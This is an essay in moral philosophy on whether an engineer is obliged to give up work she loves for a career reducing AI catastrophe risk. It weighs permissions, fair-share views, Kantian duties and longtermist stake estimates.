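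A large difference between two options can support a strong permission even if you only slightly prefer one of them, but a strong preference can't do the same when the difference is small. Suppose two careers are identical except that you would wear red-tinted glasses in one, and in the other you would wear green-tinted glasses and save many lives. Pummer thinks you would have no significant permission to choose the red one, although decades of your life are involved. Similarly, you can't let someone die to keep mud off your shoes, however much you love clean shoes, at least if this is the only chance to help that you will ever have.

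The permission mainly concerns your own life. Pummer imagines you are driving to an interview for a career in music. If you slow down, you can save a life by donating one dollar, but you will miss the interview and go into medicine, which would be better for you, though you mildly prefer music. He thinks you may keep driving, but that if you are driving a bus and it is a passenger who has the interview and mildly prefers music, you may not keep driving.

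The verdict about your own interview is hard to accept, because you would be letting someone die for a career that you only mildly prefer and that would leave you worse off. But it is also hard to reject that verdict and still accept the one about medicine and music, where choosing music leaves many people unsaved rather than one. The main difference is that the deaths in the music case are spread over decades and nobody can name the victims in advance. Anyone who thinks this difference shouldn't matter has a reason to doubt Pummer's starting point.

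### How much pay could buy out the permission

If Pummer is right, Nadia is morally permitted to turn down the lucrative safety post, because bridge work and AI work are valuable in very different ways, she would be choosing between decades of each, and she favours bridges as strongly as anyone could.

He does allow self-interest to weaken the permission. If spending two years setting up the medical company would make you rich and much happier and healthier, and lead to many deep friendships, you might have a duty to do it. But if music were your only passion and you could never return to it, he finds it plausible that you could refuse no matter how much better off you would be. Nadia's position is close to this second case, provided that leaving engineering would be permanent.

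The bored management consultant is in a weaker position. Consulting and AI policy differ, but Pummer requires her to choose consulting at least partly for something valuable in it, and choosing on a whim doesn't count. If she stays out of habit, she has no significant permission of this kind. If she stays because she likes the variety of clients, she has some permission, but it has to be strong enough to justify turning down work that would be better for other people and much better for her. So Pummer can accept the tentative principle from 80,000 Hours for many people in her position, while denying that it holds for everyone who would be better off switching.

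### What happens as the number of lives grows

Pummer doesn't say how many lives would be enough to defeat the permission. In the medicine example he says only that you would save "many lives". His view seems to imply that some number would be enough, because he treats each person you could help as a separate source of moral pressure, so the case for helping should grow with the number of people.

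When a career would save more lives, the case against refusing it gets stronger, but your permission to refuse it doesn't grow. In the example of the tinted glasses, one career saves many lives and the other saves none, yet Pummer says that they differ too little to give you a significant permission. He therefore can't be counting the lives saved among the differences that strengthen the permission. If he did, a career that saved more lives would differ more from music and so be easier to refuse, which would be absurd.

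Nadia's 80 expected lives probably fall within the range Pummer has in mind, since a doctor who saved 80 people would have saved many. If her chance of averting the catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the figure would be 800,000. Few people would accept that a musician may turn down a career certain to save 800,000 people, even if music is his only passion. Some who would not excuse him might still excuse Nadia, because there would be a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that her work made no difference to whether the catastrophe happened. If expected lives are what count, neither Scheffler's formula nor Pummer's account of features gives her that excuse. Andreas Mogensen argues that once we include people in the far future, the stakes are high enough to override any permission of Scheffler's kind.

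## The view that each person owes only a fair share

Scheffler and Pummer both compare what a helper would lose with what her help would achieve. Another way to defend Nadia is to ask how many other people could help. On the fair-share view, each person owes only what they would have to do if everyone did their part. Since billions of people have a stake in avoiding an AI catastrophe, Nadia's share might be quite small.

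### Marriage and careers

Cholbi applies the fair-share view to only one part of work, the choice of a job. He compares careers with marriage to argue that people may choose any harmless career largely by their own values, tastes and goals.

Cholbi considers a case in which Stella asks Truman to marry her. Truman likes her, but marrying her would devastate him. Stella adores him, and her family and their friends all hope he will accept, so refusing would devastate far more people. Cholbi thinks he may still refuse, because marriage is an "identity-based" choice, one in which who we are and who we will become are at stake. Choosing a career is also identity-based. A student might become a heart surgeon partly because physiology interests her and partly because of the kind of person she hopes to be.

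One weakness of the comparison is that nobody dies if Truman says no. Suppose Stella's government would execute her unless she married a foreigner, and she and Truman could divorce after three years. Then it would not be obvious that he may refuse just because marriage is an identity-based choice. The original case shows that such a choice can outweigh other people's disappointment, but Nadia needs it to outweigh 80 lives.

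Second, Truman may have reasons to refuse that don't apply to careers. Marriage involves intimacy, and nobody has a claim on another person's love. A husband who marries out of duty can't give Stella what she wants, whereas a surgeon who would rather have been a pianist can still operate successfully. Many people accept that a country fighting for its survival may conscript soldiers, but hardly anyone thinks it may force men to marry.

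Cholbi is right that a career, like a marriage, takes up decades and changes what a person cares about. That gives Nadia a reason to stay in hers, though it doesn't show how strong the reason is. It gives the bored management consultant less reason to stay. Cholbi thinks it unfortunate when people don't identify with their work, because everyone should have the opportunity to do so, but this is hardly a reason for the consultant to keep her job.

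### Gina's two offers

Cholbi holds the choice of a job to a stricter standard than the choice of a career. Within a career, he says, we should choose a job that lets us do our fair share to make the world better. An architect, for example, can design prisons or homes for homeless people, and a neuroscientist can study how to make cigarettes more addictive or how to treat addiction.

Cholbi applies this standard to Gina, the biochemist choosing between laboratory research and lobbying. Immunology research at a university might eventually lead to treatments for unpleasant but not life-threatening diseases. Lobbying for a company called ChemStart could help win approval for a drug that would prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year. Cholbi thinks it is permissible for her to choose the university, since she would be doing her fair share there.

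Cholbi worries that similar offers would keep coming, and he also points out that ChemStart could hire any of several other chemists. But if one of them would lobby just as well, Gina would save no extra children by taking the job, and even a maximalist could let her refuse. This reason doesn't apply to Nadia, because her 1 in 100 million chance is by assumption the difference she herself would make. Cholbi also concedes that it might be reasonable to require Gina to lobby if she would never face such a choice again, or if nobody else could do it.

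The example makes it hard to distinguish careers from jobs. Laboratory research and lobbying are different sorts of work, so by Cholbi's definition they seem to be different careers. If Gina is choosing between careers, she is free to choose and doesn't need to show that the university job does enough good. If both are jobs within biochemistry, someone could equally say that working on bridges and working on AI systems are two jobs within safety engineering, and Nadia would lose her freedom to choose just because of how the work is classified.

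Some jobs also matter more to people than some careers do. A village doctor who has treated the same families for 30 years might lose more by moving to a city hospital than a young accountant would by becoming a teacher. It seems better to apply the fair-share standard to both jobs and careers, and to ask how much of a person's life a change would disrupt.

### Murphy's principle

Cholbi treats improving the world as a collective obligation. He writes that we are "responsible to the world but not for the world." A person's share of this obligation is likely to be larger if they have benefited from just institutions, have had a happy and prosperous life, or have more professional options, and smaller if unjust institutions have wronged them. Nadia, who has a good salary and could retrain, probably has a larger share than most.

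Liam Murphy introduced this theory in *The demands of beneficence* (1993). His "Compliance Condition" holds that a principle of beneficence should not demand more of a person because other people are expected to do less. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Murphy argues that the general complaint about excessive demands does little more than affirm the status quo. He objects instead that utilitarianism is unfair to those who comply when others don't.

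To apply his principle to Nadia, we would:

1. Imagine that everyone complies with the duty of beneficence from now on.
2. Divide the work in whatever way would do the most good, and estimate how much Nadia would sacrifice.
3. Require her to do as much good as she can in the actual world, without sacrificing more than that.

Schroeder's *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence* describes the standard counterexample, in which Megan and Nick walk past a shallow pond where two children are drowning. Megan saves one, and Nick keeps walking. If Nick had done his part, Megan would have had to save only one child, so Murphy's principle allows her to leave the other to drown. Murphy accepts this result, although Schroeder thinks he would have liked to avoid it. *Give Till It Hurts?* reports a larger version by Richard Arneson, in which a hundred people are drowning and a hundred bystanders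 each have a life preserver within reach. Under Murphy's principle, one bystander, Mel, has to throw only one life preserver, even if the other 99 bystanders do nothing.

Megan can fairly complain that she shouldn't have to suffer for Nick's failure. But *Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) points out that the people who still need help shouldn't have to suffer for it either, and they have much more to lose than she does.

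In *Fairness and Fair Shares*, Horton (2011) tries to keep Murphy's idea without this result. Murphy denies that it is unfair, in the usual sense, to require people to do more than their share, because the requirement is the same for everyone. Horton objects that a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month's extra work and then demands a second month is unfair even if he treats every prisoner this way. Horton thinks Megan would be right to call the extra demand unfair, but that unfairness comes in degrees and other considerations can outweigh it. A second rescue would be a small burden for her, so the child's life easily outweighs the unfairness. If the extra burden were heavy enough, the unfairness could be decisive even when others had a great deal to gain.

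This principle is better than Murphy's, and it helps Nadia, who would lose far more than Megan. But Horton doesn't say how much unfairness outweighs a given number of lives. Nadia has the same problem with Scheffler's multiplier, although she now has another reason to think the multiplier should be large.

### What a fair share of the work on AI risk would be

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the field could usefully employ a million people, far more than work in it now, and that a billion people could contribute something. The field would then need one in every thousand of them.

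Dividing the work equally would give each person a thousandth of a career, or about 80 hours. That much work from each of a billion untrained people would be useless for technical research, though it might be enough for them to learn about the subject and press their governments to act.

A lottery would avoid this problem by giving each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to switch. For Nadia, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a quarter of an 80-year life amounts, on average, to losing about a week. Juries and military drafts sometimes work in a similar way. But nobody has held this lottery, so Nadia can't say that she entered and wasn't picked. She could draw a number privately, and she would almost certainly go on designing bridges, having done her fair share. If only a few thousand other people did the same, though, the field would gain only a handful of workers.

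A lottery would also ignore people's abilities and wishes. Under Murphy's division, the work would instead go to people who would be good at it and lose little by doing it. If there are a million such people, Nadia would not be among them, but the bored consultant might be, and the consultant's fair share would then be a complete change of career. The work would also go to Nadia if she had a rare skill the field badly needed.

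People who weren't called on to do the work could help pay for it. If each worker cost $200,000 a year, a million workers would cost $200 billion a year, or $200 from each of a billion contributors. Given her salary, Nadia might owe ten times that, or $2,000. Under Murphy's principle, she would owe no more even if hardly anyone else paid. But if Megan must save the second child, it is hard to believe that Nadia may stop at $2,000 when she could easily afford $4,000. The fair-share view is therefore a better defense of keeping her career than of limiting how much she gives.

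Murphy's principle has an even odder consequence for AI. Schroeder notes that it requires nothing of anyone who would be better off overall if everybody complied. Suppose other people's neglect has left Nadia with a 3% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and full compliance would remove nearly all of this risk in exchange for a small part of her income. She would be better off under full compliance, so she would owe nothing now. Most other people would be in the same position, so fewer people would be required to act as their neglect made the world more dangerous.

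### Paying through another cause

Gina does her share through immunology, so Cholbi evidently doesn't think everyone must work on the same problem. He adds that people who can't find a suitable job should try to do their share outside work, through volunteering or charity. He offers this as a fallback, but if Nadia's donations do as much good as a suitable job would, it shouldn't matter that she gives outside work. Her bridges are useful too, and may already be part of her share.

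However, everyone could do their share in this sense and still leave a problem that threatens them all unattended. Each passenger on a sinking ship could help by comforting the children, leaving nobody to work the pumps. Murphy's principle is stricter. It limits how much Nadia must sacrifice, but requires her to do as much good as she can within that limit. If her $2,000 would do the most good in AI safety, she should give it there rather than to a museum.

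Schroeder gives a different account of what a member of a group owes. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol, who play in a piano trio, agree to paint David's house in return for rehearsing there. Alice falls ill, and Bob and Carol stop once they have painted two thirds. David can reasonably reply that all three owe him a painted house. For Schroeder, a group with a duty needs a plan and a back-up plan for when some members don't do their part. When Nick walks away, the only reasonable back-up plan is for Megan to save the second child, so she must. For famine relief there are many reasonable plans, and until the group chooses one, no member has to do everything that one possible plan would require of her.

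Reducing AI risk looks more like famine relief. Governments could regulate AI companies, train specialists at public expense or fund research through a tax, and few of these plans require a bridge engineer to change careers. Schroeder thinks that members of a group without a plan should help make one, for instance by voting, lobbying and protesting. Nadia could do all of this in her spare time. But if a catastrophe were close and only a few people could help, every reasonable plan might include them, which would put them in Megan's position.

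Schroeder also admits that this approach probably works only if the duty to help doesn't come from other people's need alone. If need alone creates the duty, as Singer believes, each of us has it as an individual, regardless of what our group has planned.

### Kant's imperfect duty

Immanuel Kant also thought that we must help others but need not do everything we can for them. He argued that we all want help when we are in need, so we can't consistently will a world in which nobody helps anyone. He concluded that we must make other people's happiness one of our ends. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant says that this duty governs our maxims, roughly the policies we act on, and leaves us latitude over how and how much to help. Philosophers call such a duty imperfect, whereas a perfect duty, such as repaying a debt, fixes what we must do.

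Kant says that we must sacrifice part of our welfare for others, but that nobody can set the exact limits. He adds that a policy of giving up one's own happiness and "true wants" for other people's would contradict itself if everyone adopted it. If designing bridges is one of Nadia's true wants, this is a reason to think she may keep doing it. Kant also lets people choose which occupation to train for, but he says so when discussing the duty to develop our own talents, so it doesn't settle how much a career should do for others.

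Scholars disagree about how much latitude Kant allows in the duty to help others. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, contrasts a "rigorist" reading, on which only another duty can excuse us from helping when we could, with a "latitudinal" one, on which we may sometimes pursue our own interests instead. The rigorists rely on a passage in which Kant says that latitude permits us only to limit one duty by another, as when love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbour, and not to make exceptions. Galvin takes the passage as an example of how latitude works, not as a complete account of it. He argues that if a weightier duty were the only excuse, we would have to follow that duty and would have no real latitude.

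On the rigorist reading, Nadia needs another duty to justify staying. Vogt thinks that Kant's duty to cultivate our own capacities significantly limits what we owe to others. But Nadia would also develop her capacities by learning to work on AI, so this duty doesn't clearly favour staying in bridge work. The latitudinal reading lets her stay because she loves the work, provided she is committed to helping people in some other way. In *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence*, Formosa and Sticker likewise argue that we may put our own ends first, that doing more for others is more virtuous, and that indifference to them is a vice.

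The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* raises the objection that latitude by itself ignores how much we would lose by helping, so it could let Nadia refuse to help someone even if she only had to press a button. Some Kantians reply that a person who refused would not really have made other people's happiness one of her ends. This reply is plausible, but it makes Nadia's permission to stay depend on what she would lose by leaving, so the bored consultant can't rely on latitude alone.

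An imperfect duty can also require more than a fair share. *Distributive justice and beneficence* describes it as a duty to contribute substantially, relative to one's ability, over a lifetime. If a billion people were sharing the cost of AI safety, $200 a year might be a fair share, but for a well-paid engineer it would not be a substantial contribution to other people's lives. On this view, Nadia should do much more, though she may choose the cause and keep her career.

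### Shares between generations

All the work of preventing an AI catastrophe in the coming decades falls on people alive now, but most of the benefits could go to later generations. Andreas Mogensen argues that appeals to fair shares increase what morality demands of people today, instead of limiting it, once those generations count.

One response is that future people have weaker claims on us. *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* (Floris 2026) defends a view of this kind, though it concerns people's moral status, which determines the strength of their rights, rather than how generations should divide burdens. Floris argues that people in the distant future already have rights against us because they are "expected persons", who are sufficiently likely to exist. We can wrong them now by ignoring their interests, even if a later generation repairs the damage before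 they are born. But Floris argues that their present status is lower than ours, since we care about expected persons only because we value actual persons, and the source of a value is more valuable than what derives from it.

It follows that when equally weighty interests conflict, those of people alive now should come first. For example, if we could use the same money either to protect distant generations from the worst effects of climate change or to feed people who are starving today, and the interests at stake were equal, we should feed the starving. But future people's vital interests can outweigh our trivial ones. Floris concludes that improving the distant future can be one of our main moral priorities, but not the most important one.

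Expected persons may not have lower moral status just because they don't exist yet. If we care about them because they will one day be actual persons, we could give their interests full weight and discount them only for the chance that they will never exist. Floris's climate example is also about how well future people will live, whereas after human extinction there would be no future people. Whether we can wrong people by preventing them from ever existing is a further question.

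Floris's argument doesn't affect Nadia's total of 80 lives, which includes nobody from future generations. It would matter only if someone added those generations.

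## Whether very large stakes cancel the permission not to switch

Nadia's figure of 80 lives counts only people alive today. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be born afterwards, and longtermists think this would be the greater part of the loss. Counting future people raises the stakes so much that a permission like Scheffler's may no longer allow her not to switch careers.

### How many lives are at stake

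Andreas Mogensen's paper "Moral Demands and the Far Future" starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many people could live in the future. Mogensen (2019) explains in *What does the future ask of us?*, a talk version of the paper, that the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and support at least a billion people at a time. That leaves room for about 10¹⁶ future lives of about a century each.

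Multiplying 10¹⁶ lives by Nadia's 1 in 100 million chance of averting the catastrophe gives an expected 100 million lives saved. Under Scheffler's formula, she may refuse to give up a quarter of a life only if her multiplier, M, is at least 400 million. Mogensen calculates that someone who had to give up a whole life for the same reduction in risk would need an M of 100 million to be permitted to refuse. He calls weights this large "beyond obscene".

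Other estimates of the future give very different results. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) report in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill expect 10¹⁴ future people if humanity stays on Earth, and far more if there is even a small chance that it spreads to other stars. Schmidt and Barrett also note that averting extinction now achieves much less if the risk stays high afterwards. For instance, if ten billion people live in each century and every century brings a 10% risk of extinction, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average, for a total of 100 billion lives.

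| Lives counted | Number | Expected lives saved by Nadia's switch | M she needs in order to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 80 | 320 |
| Future people, with a 10% risk of extinction every century | 100 billion | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Future people, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for Earth | 10¹⁴ | 1 million | 4 million |
| Future people, Bostrom's estimate | 10¹⁶ | 100 million | 400 million |

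All the rows about future people are based on the assumption that it is better for more happy people to exist. Some philosophers deny this but still think it is bad to create people whose lives are full of suffering. Mogensen argues that the future matters enormously on their view too. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills young children, affects about 1 in 320,000 newborns in the United States, and at that rate 10¹⁶ lives would include some 30 billion victims. This is a reason to make the future less painful, but it gives Nadia no reason to ensure that future people exist.

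### The stakes-sensitivity argument

A utilitarian can move directly from these numbers to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that people who reject utilitarianism should reach a similar conclusion:

1. When a great deal of value is at stake, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and people's permissions to favour themselves are comparatively minor, they ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
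2. The most important decisions people face today are of this kind.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

They count career choice among these decisions, at least for most people in rich countries. They accept that some permissions may hold whatever the stakes, such as a permission to save your own child. But they say a career that helps the long-term future, though it may involve sacrifices, involves none close to those that morality could never demand.

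Whether the argument applies to Nadia depends on what "comparatively minor" means. If her permission is minor because it is small compared with 100 million lives, then almost any permission is minor, and she might have to give up her life as readily as her job. If a permission has to be minor in itself, a permission to avoid losing a quarter of a life doesn't qualify. Greaves and MacAskill describe their first premise as very similar to Singer's moderate principle, which lets Nadia keep work she loves. Read that way, the argument doesn't apply to her, but it does apply to the bored consultant and to someone who has already decided to take up altruistic work and is choosing between AI and global health.

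*In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, supports the premise with an example. You can press a button that saves a drowning stranger or one that supports the arts, but not both. Some people may think an art lover is free to support the arts, but choosing the arts would clearly be indecent if the other button would prevent a genocide. The example convincingly shows that higher stakes can cancel a permission to favour the causes you care about. But pressing either button requires no sacrifice, so the example is weak evidence about cases that require a large one.

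The post also argues that good people want to choose well when the stakes are high, whether or not philosophers call the best choice a duty. That gives Nadia a reason to take the case for switching seriously, but someone can accept the argument and still defend her right to stay.

### Jones and the World Cup

Greaves and MacAskill's original 2019 version of the argument used a broader premise, that when the stakes are high, prohibitions and permissions tend to be insignificant in comparison, so we ought simply to do whatever is best. Mogensen calls this the Stakes Principle in *Staking Our Future* and argues that it is false.

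His counterexample comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful shocks. We can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour left to run. Many people think we should free him no matter how many people are watching. But with enough viewers, the total value of their enjoyment would exceed the value of sparing Jones an hour of pain. So a very large amount of value can be at stake without settling what we ought to do.

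Someone might reply that no amount of football could outweigh Jones's pain, so freeing him has the better outcome. Mogensen responds that sparing a large number of people a pain slightly milder than Jones's would be better than sparing Jones, that sparing a much larger number a slightly milder pain would be better again, and so on down to the annoyance of missing a match. If each step is an improvement, the last outcome is better than the first. Mogensen thinks that "better than" carries over from step to step but "ought to be chosen over" does not, so we may still have to free Jones.

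This defeats the broad principle, but it doesn't help Nadia much, because other people stand to lose their lives rather than an hour of television. She could reply that her switch gives each of them only a tiny chance of benefiting. Mogensen rejects the idea that a certain benefit to one person always takes priority over tiny chances of benefit for many. Anyone who accepted it would have to treat one dying patient instead of vaccinating a population, even if the vaccine would save millions.

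### The non-identity problem

Mogensen's main objection starts from the non-identity problem. Our choices affect who meets whom and when they have children, and so which people will exist. If we leave a worse world to people in the distant future, we may not have made any of them worse off, because they would not have existed in the better world.

In Mogensen's example, Hiroko has an infection that will make her child blind if she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be able to see. Suppose that blindness makes a life go somewhat less well. Many people think that Hiroko ought to wait, but if she doesn't, her blind child could not complain, because that child would never have existed if she had waited.

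Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better but doubts that it is a duty. If Hiroko could only have a blind child, she would be allowed to have that child instead of none. If she could only have a sighted child, she would be allowed to have none. It would then be surprising if she were forbidden to have a blind child when she could have a sighted one, and Mogensen thinks anyone who claims she is forbidden owes an explanation. If she is allowed not to wait once, she is presumably allowed to make the same choice any number of times. The total value lost could then grow without limit and still not create a duty to wait.

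He suggests that the prospect of a good life gives us only a permitting reason to create it. That reason could justify having a child despite the burden on other people, but could never make it wrong to have no child. The prospect of a life full of suffering, however, gives us a requiring reason not to create it.

If this is right, the 100 million future lives could help to justify Nadia in disappointing people who were relying on her by switching, but they couldn't make it wrong for her to stay. Only people who would exist whatever she did would count towards a duty to switch, and the multiplier she needs would fall back to 320. Mogensen mostly discusses making future lives better, not preventing extinction. But his suggestion applies to extinction too, since the reason for wanting humanity to continue would largely be that more people could have good lives.

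Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly ought to fight climate change, even though most of the damage will fall on people who are not yet born and climate policy will change who those people are. This is a good reply where future people will exist and live in bad conditions because of us. It is less convincing about extinction, because nobody suffers from never having been born. One can consistently hold that we must leave a decent world to any future people and deny that we must ensure that future people exist.

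The same problem affects Sobel's point about the burdens on people left unhelped. Mogensen observes that a morality that lets us neglect the far future doesn't usually burden the people living then, because they would not have existed if we had acted differently. Utilitarianism, however, would burden people who are poor today by requiring those who could help them to work on the long-term future instead. Sobel's point still holds for people alive now whom an AI catastrophe would kill.

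In *The paralysis argument* (2021), Mogensen and MacAskill argue that because everyday actions have unforeseeable effects, ordinary rules against causing harm seem to imply that we should do as little as possible. They think the most promising way to avoid this conclusion is to accept a very demanding duty of beneficence focused on the long term.

### Future generations and fair shares

If future lives do count towards a duty, the fair-share view may not limit that duty. To show this, Mogensen uses an economic model of saving in which everyone within a generation is equally rich. Invested wealth earns a return r, humanity has a small chance δ of dying out in each period, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. To do the most good, each generation should save roughly (r − δ)/(ηr) of its output. With a return of 4%, a 0.1% chance of extinction and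 η equal to 1, it should save about 97%.

Setting η at 2 reduces this to just under half. But that means caring much more about inequality, which would require rich people today to give even more to the poor.

These savings do so much good only because later generations keep investing them. If our children were going to spend everything, we would have much less reason to save. So the assumption that everyone complies, which makes each person's share of famine relief small, makes this generation's share of saving enormous. Our ancestors' failure to do their part would not reduce our share either, because Murphy's principle concerns only compliance from now on.

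Southan's *Summary* of the paper applies the point to survival. Protecting the world now achieves a great deal if later generations will all look after it, but not much if they will let it fall apart. For Nadia, that could be the difference between 1,000 expected lives and 100 million.

Full compliance would also help Nadia, however, because many of the other people alive today who would do their part would be better suited to the work. Whether the field would still need her depends on how many people it could use. If even the hundred-millionth worker reduced the risk slightly, the 10¹⁶ lives at stake might be enough to require nearly everybody to switch. If extra workers only got in the way, Nadia could stay in her current career however large the future might be.

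The savings model also casts doubt on Ashford's and Railton's claim that morality demands so much only because the world is in such a bad state. Nobody in the model is poorer than their contemporaries, and there is no emergency, but utilitarianism still requires people to live on about 3% of what they produce. By the same reasoning, a utilitarian Nadia would not be free to return to working on bridges once the danger from AI had passed, because she could probably still do something to improve the long-term future. Non-utilitarians can reject these demands more easily, because the savings would mainly enrich descendants who were going to be richer than us anyway, and a duty to rescue people doesn't imply a duty to make better-off people even richer.

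### Whether a fixed multiplier is the right model

A multiplier of 400 million is indefensible, because it would let Nadia keep her career even if giving it up were certain to save 99 million people. So anyone who accepts Scheffler's formula and gives full weight to 10¹⁶ future lives should conclude that she must switch.

But the same assumptions lead to demands just as hard to believe. Suppose M is 1,000, which is generous for a sacrifice as large as hers. Her loss of a quarter of a life then counts as 250 lives. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, anyone who could reduce the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 40 trillion would have to make the same sacrifice. Nobody could tell whether a person with so little influence was reducing the risk at all.

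Perhaps it is a mistake to multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill consider a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble would save a thousand times as many people in expectation, but it seems permissible to save the 1,000. They regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They tentatively stand by the argument, partly because theories that avoid such gambles have strange implications of their own, and partly because society as a whole can reduce the risk by much more than any one person can.

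Nadia's chance is not absurdly small by everyday standards. On the figures Greaves and MacAskill use, wearing a seat belt on a 15-mile drive reduces your risk of dying by about 1 in 100 million, and it is sensible to wear one, though doing so is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a quarter of your life. A rule of ignoring such chances would also mean that each person has no reason to contribute, even when many people together would almost certainly succeed.

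### Riedener on authenticity and meaning

Stefan Riedener thinks no fixed multiplier could explain what is wrong with letting concern for the far future decide everything. The argument for doing so would be no more convincing if there were going to be a thousand times as many future people, so the problem can't be that we have set the multiplier too low. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* (2025), Riedener argues instead that caring about far-future people as much as about strangers alive today would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful.

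Riedener illustrates authenticity with Leah, who teaches Zen although she finds meditation tedious and doesn't really understand the philosophy. She has arranged her life around something whose value she can't appreciate. He thinks people who work for the far future are in a similar position. In a million years, our descendants may enjoy "schmusic", performed with magnets for people who can sense magnetic fields, along with kinds of friendship and virtue that we can't imagine. We can hope they live well, but we can't appreciate what would make their lives good.

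On meaning, he describes Egan, a sperm donor, and Djamila, who raises the resulting child, Imani. Both helped cause Imani's happy life, but it makes Djamila's life more meaningful than Egan's, because Imani's friendships, virtues and love of the accordion reflect Djamila's care and character. Our influence on people in a million years would be more like Egan's. We might help bring them into existence, but hardly anything good in their lives would reflect who we are.

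Riedener assumes that well-being consists at least partly of a variety of goods, such as friendship and achievement. If only pleasure mattered, we could appreciate what was good in a life a million years from now. He also accepts that we should do much more for the far future than we do, but he claims that we have to weigh these considerations over a whole life. Someone who always let the far future decide, and used effects on present people only to break ties, would be alienated from nearly everything she could value or directly influence. He thinks morality can't demand such a life, however many future people there might be.

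This means Nadia doesn't have to give everything to the far future, but it doesn't clearly let her keep her current career. After switching, she would still have her family and friends, and she might come to enjoy the technical problems. Riedener gives the example of Kaya, a politician who works to improve schools in Eritrea when she could do slightly more good as a consultant who funds better conditions on Chinese factory farms. He thinks Kaya's choice may well be admirable if the difference isn't too vast, but on these numbers the difference in Nadia's case is vast.

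Authenticity also seems unlikely to weaken a claim to rescue. If a drowning man loved music you couldn't stand and followed a religion you didn't understand, you would have just as much reason to pull him out. Riedener could answer that you share many other goods with this man, and perhaps none with people living a million years from now. But his argument barely applies to people born in the next couple of centuries, whom he counts as roughly our contemporaries. He also says that if we could fairly directly save quadrillions of people alive now, this would outweigh almost any other concern.

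### Counting only people alive now

An argument for switching that counts only present people avoids most of these difficulties. These people already exist, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise. We can appreciate what makes their lives good, and we don't need a theory about the value of creating new people to see that it would be terrible if everyone now alive died.

But the stakes of Nadia's choice then fall back to 80 lives in expectation. A surgeon might save that many over a career, and Todd estimates that a graduate who donates might too. If 80 lives are enough to cancel her permission not to switch, they would also cancel the permissions of many people whose choices have nothing to do with AI. Someone who counts only present people therefore can't argue that her choice has uniquely high stakes, and has to defend something close to Singer's strong principle.

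Nadia has little self-interested reason to switch. She is one of the people who would die, but switching would improve her chance of survival by only 1 in 100 million. If she cared about 50 relatives and friends as much as herself, the benefit to all of them would be worth about half a millionth of a life to her, compared with a loss of a quarter of a life. She would have to care that much about 25 million people for the benefit to them and herself to match her loss. She might switch out of fear for the people she loves, but almost all of the expected benefit would go to strangers.

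For the same reason, duties to family add little to the case that Nadia must switch careers. If she had a daughter, she might have to make large sacrifices to protect her from a serious danger. But switching would improve the girl's chance of survival by only 1 in 100 million, which is less than the girl would gain by avoiding one ten-mile car journey.

What everyone does together matters much more to Nadia. If a larger field would lower her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 3% to 1%, she has a strong selfish reason to want other people to join it. It would then be unfair for her to enjoy the protection and leave all the sacrifices to them. But she could do her part through taxes or donations without giving up her work on bridges.

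### War and other emergencies

People commonly accept that an emergency can suspend ordinary freedoms. Greaves and MacAskill note that in wartime people plausibly lose their usual permission to consume luxuries, to live with their families and even to avoid serious risks to their lives. Their example is a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. Enlisting would hardly change any other person's prospects, but they think people in at least some situations like his were clearly morally obliged to act, and that the most natural explanation is how much was at stake.

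The Briton resembles Nadia more closely than a vaccination campaign does, because a single soldier almost certainly won't decide who wins. If he had a duty to fight, then a tiny chance of affecting the outcome doesn't always excuse us from large sacrifices. Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. This matters more for a doctor who would have to leave her patients than for Nadia.

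The size of the stakes may not fully explain the Briton's duty, however. Ireland was neutral in that war, and tens of thousands of Irish people joined the British forces. An Irish volunteer could do as much to defeat Germany as a British one. Many people admire the volunteers without thinking that everyone who stayed in Ireland acted wrongly. If they are right, the Briton's duty came partly from his country being at war. No country would be neutral in an AI catastrophe, so in this respect Nadia is closer to the Briton. But no government has asked her to serve, and one that organised an effort to prevent such a catastrophe might want her to stay in her current job. Britain kept many engineers out of the armed forces because it needed them in their existing jobs.

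Emergencies are also usually short. Suppose a river is about to flood a town. Everyone who can fill sandbags tonight ought to do so, although one person's bags will probably make no difference. If the river threatened the town every day for 30 years, the council should tax everyone and hire a crew, and nobody would blame a baker for keeping his job. His choice would be harder to defend if the council refused to hire anyone and the flood wall were about to fail for lack of workers. Experts disagree about whether AI puts us in that last situation.

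### Five years or a working life

Cullity (2018), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, distinguishes the breadth of moral demands (how much of our lives they reach into) from their depth (how much of our own welfare we must give up to meet them). A five-year demand is likely to have less of both than a career-long one. Nadia could return to working on bridges at 41, after a year of retraining and five years of work on AI risk, and her project would survive the interruption.

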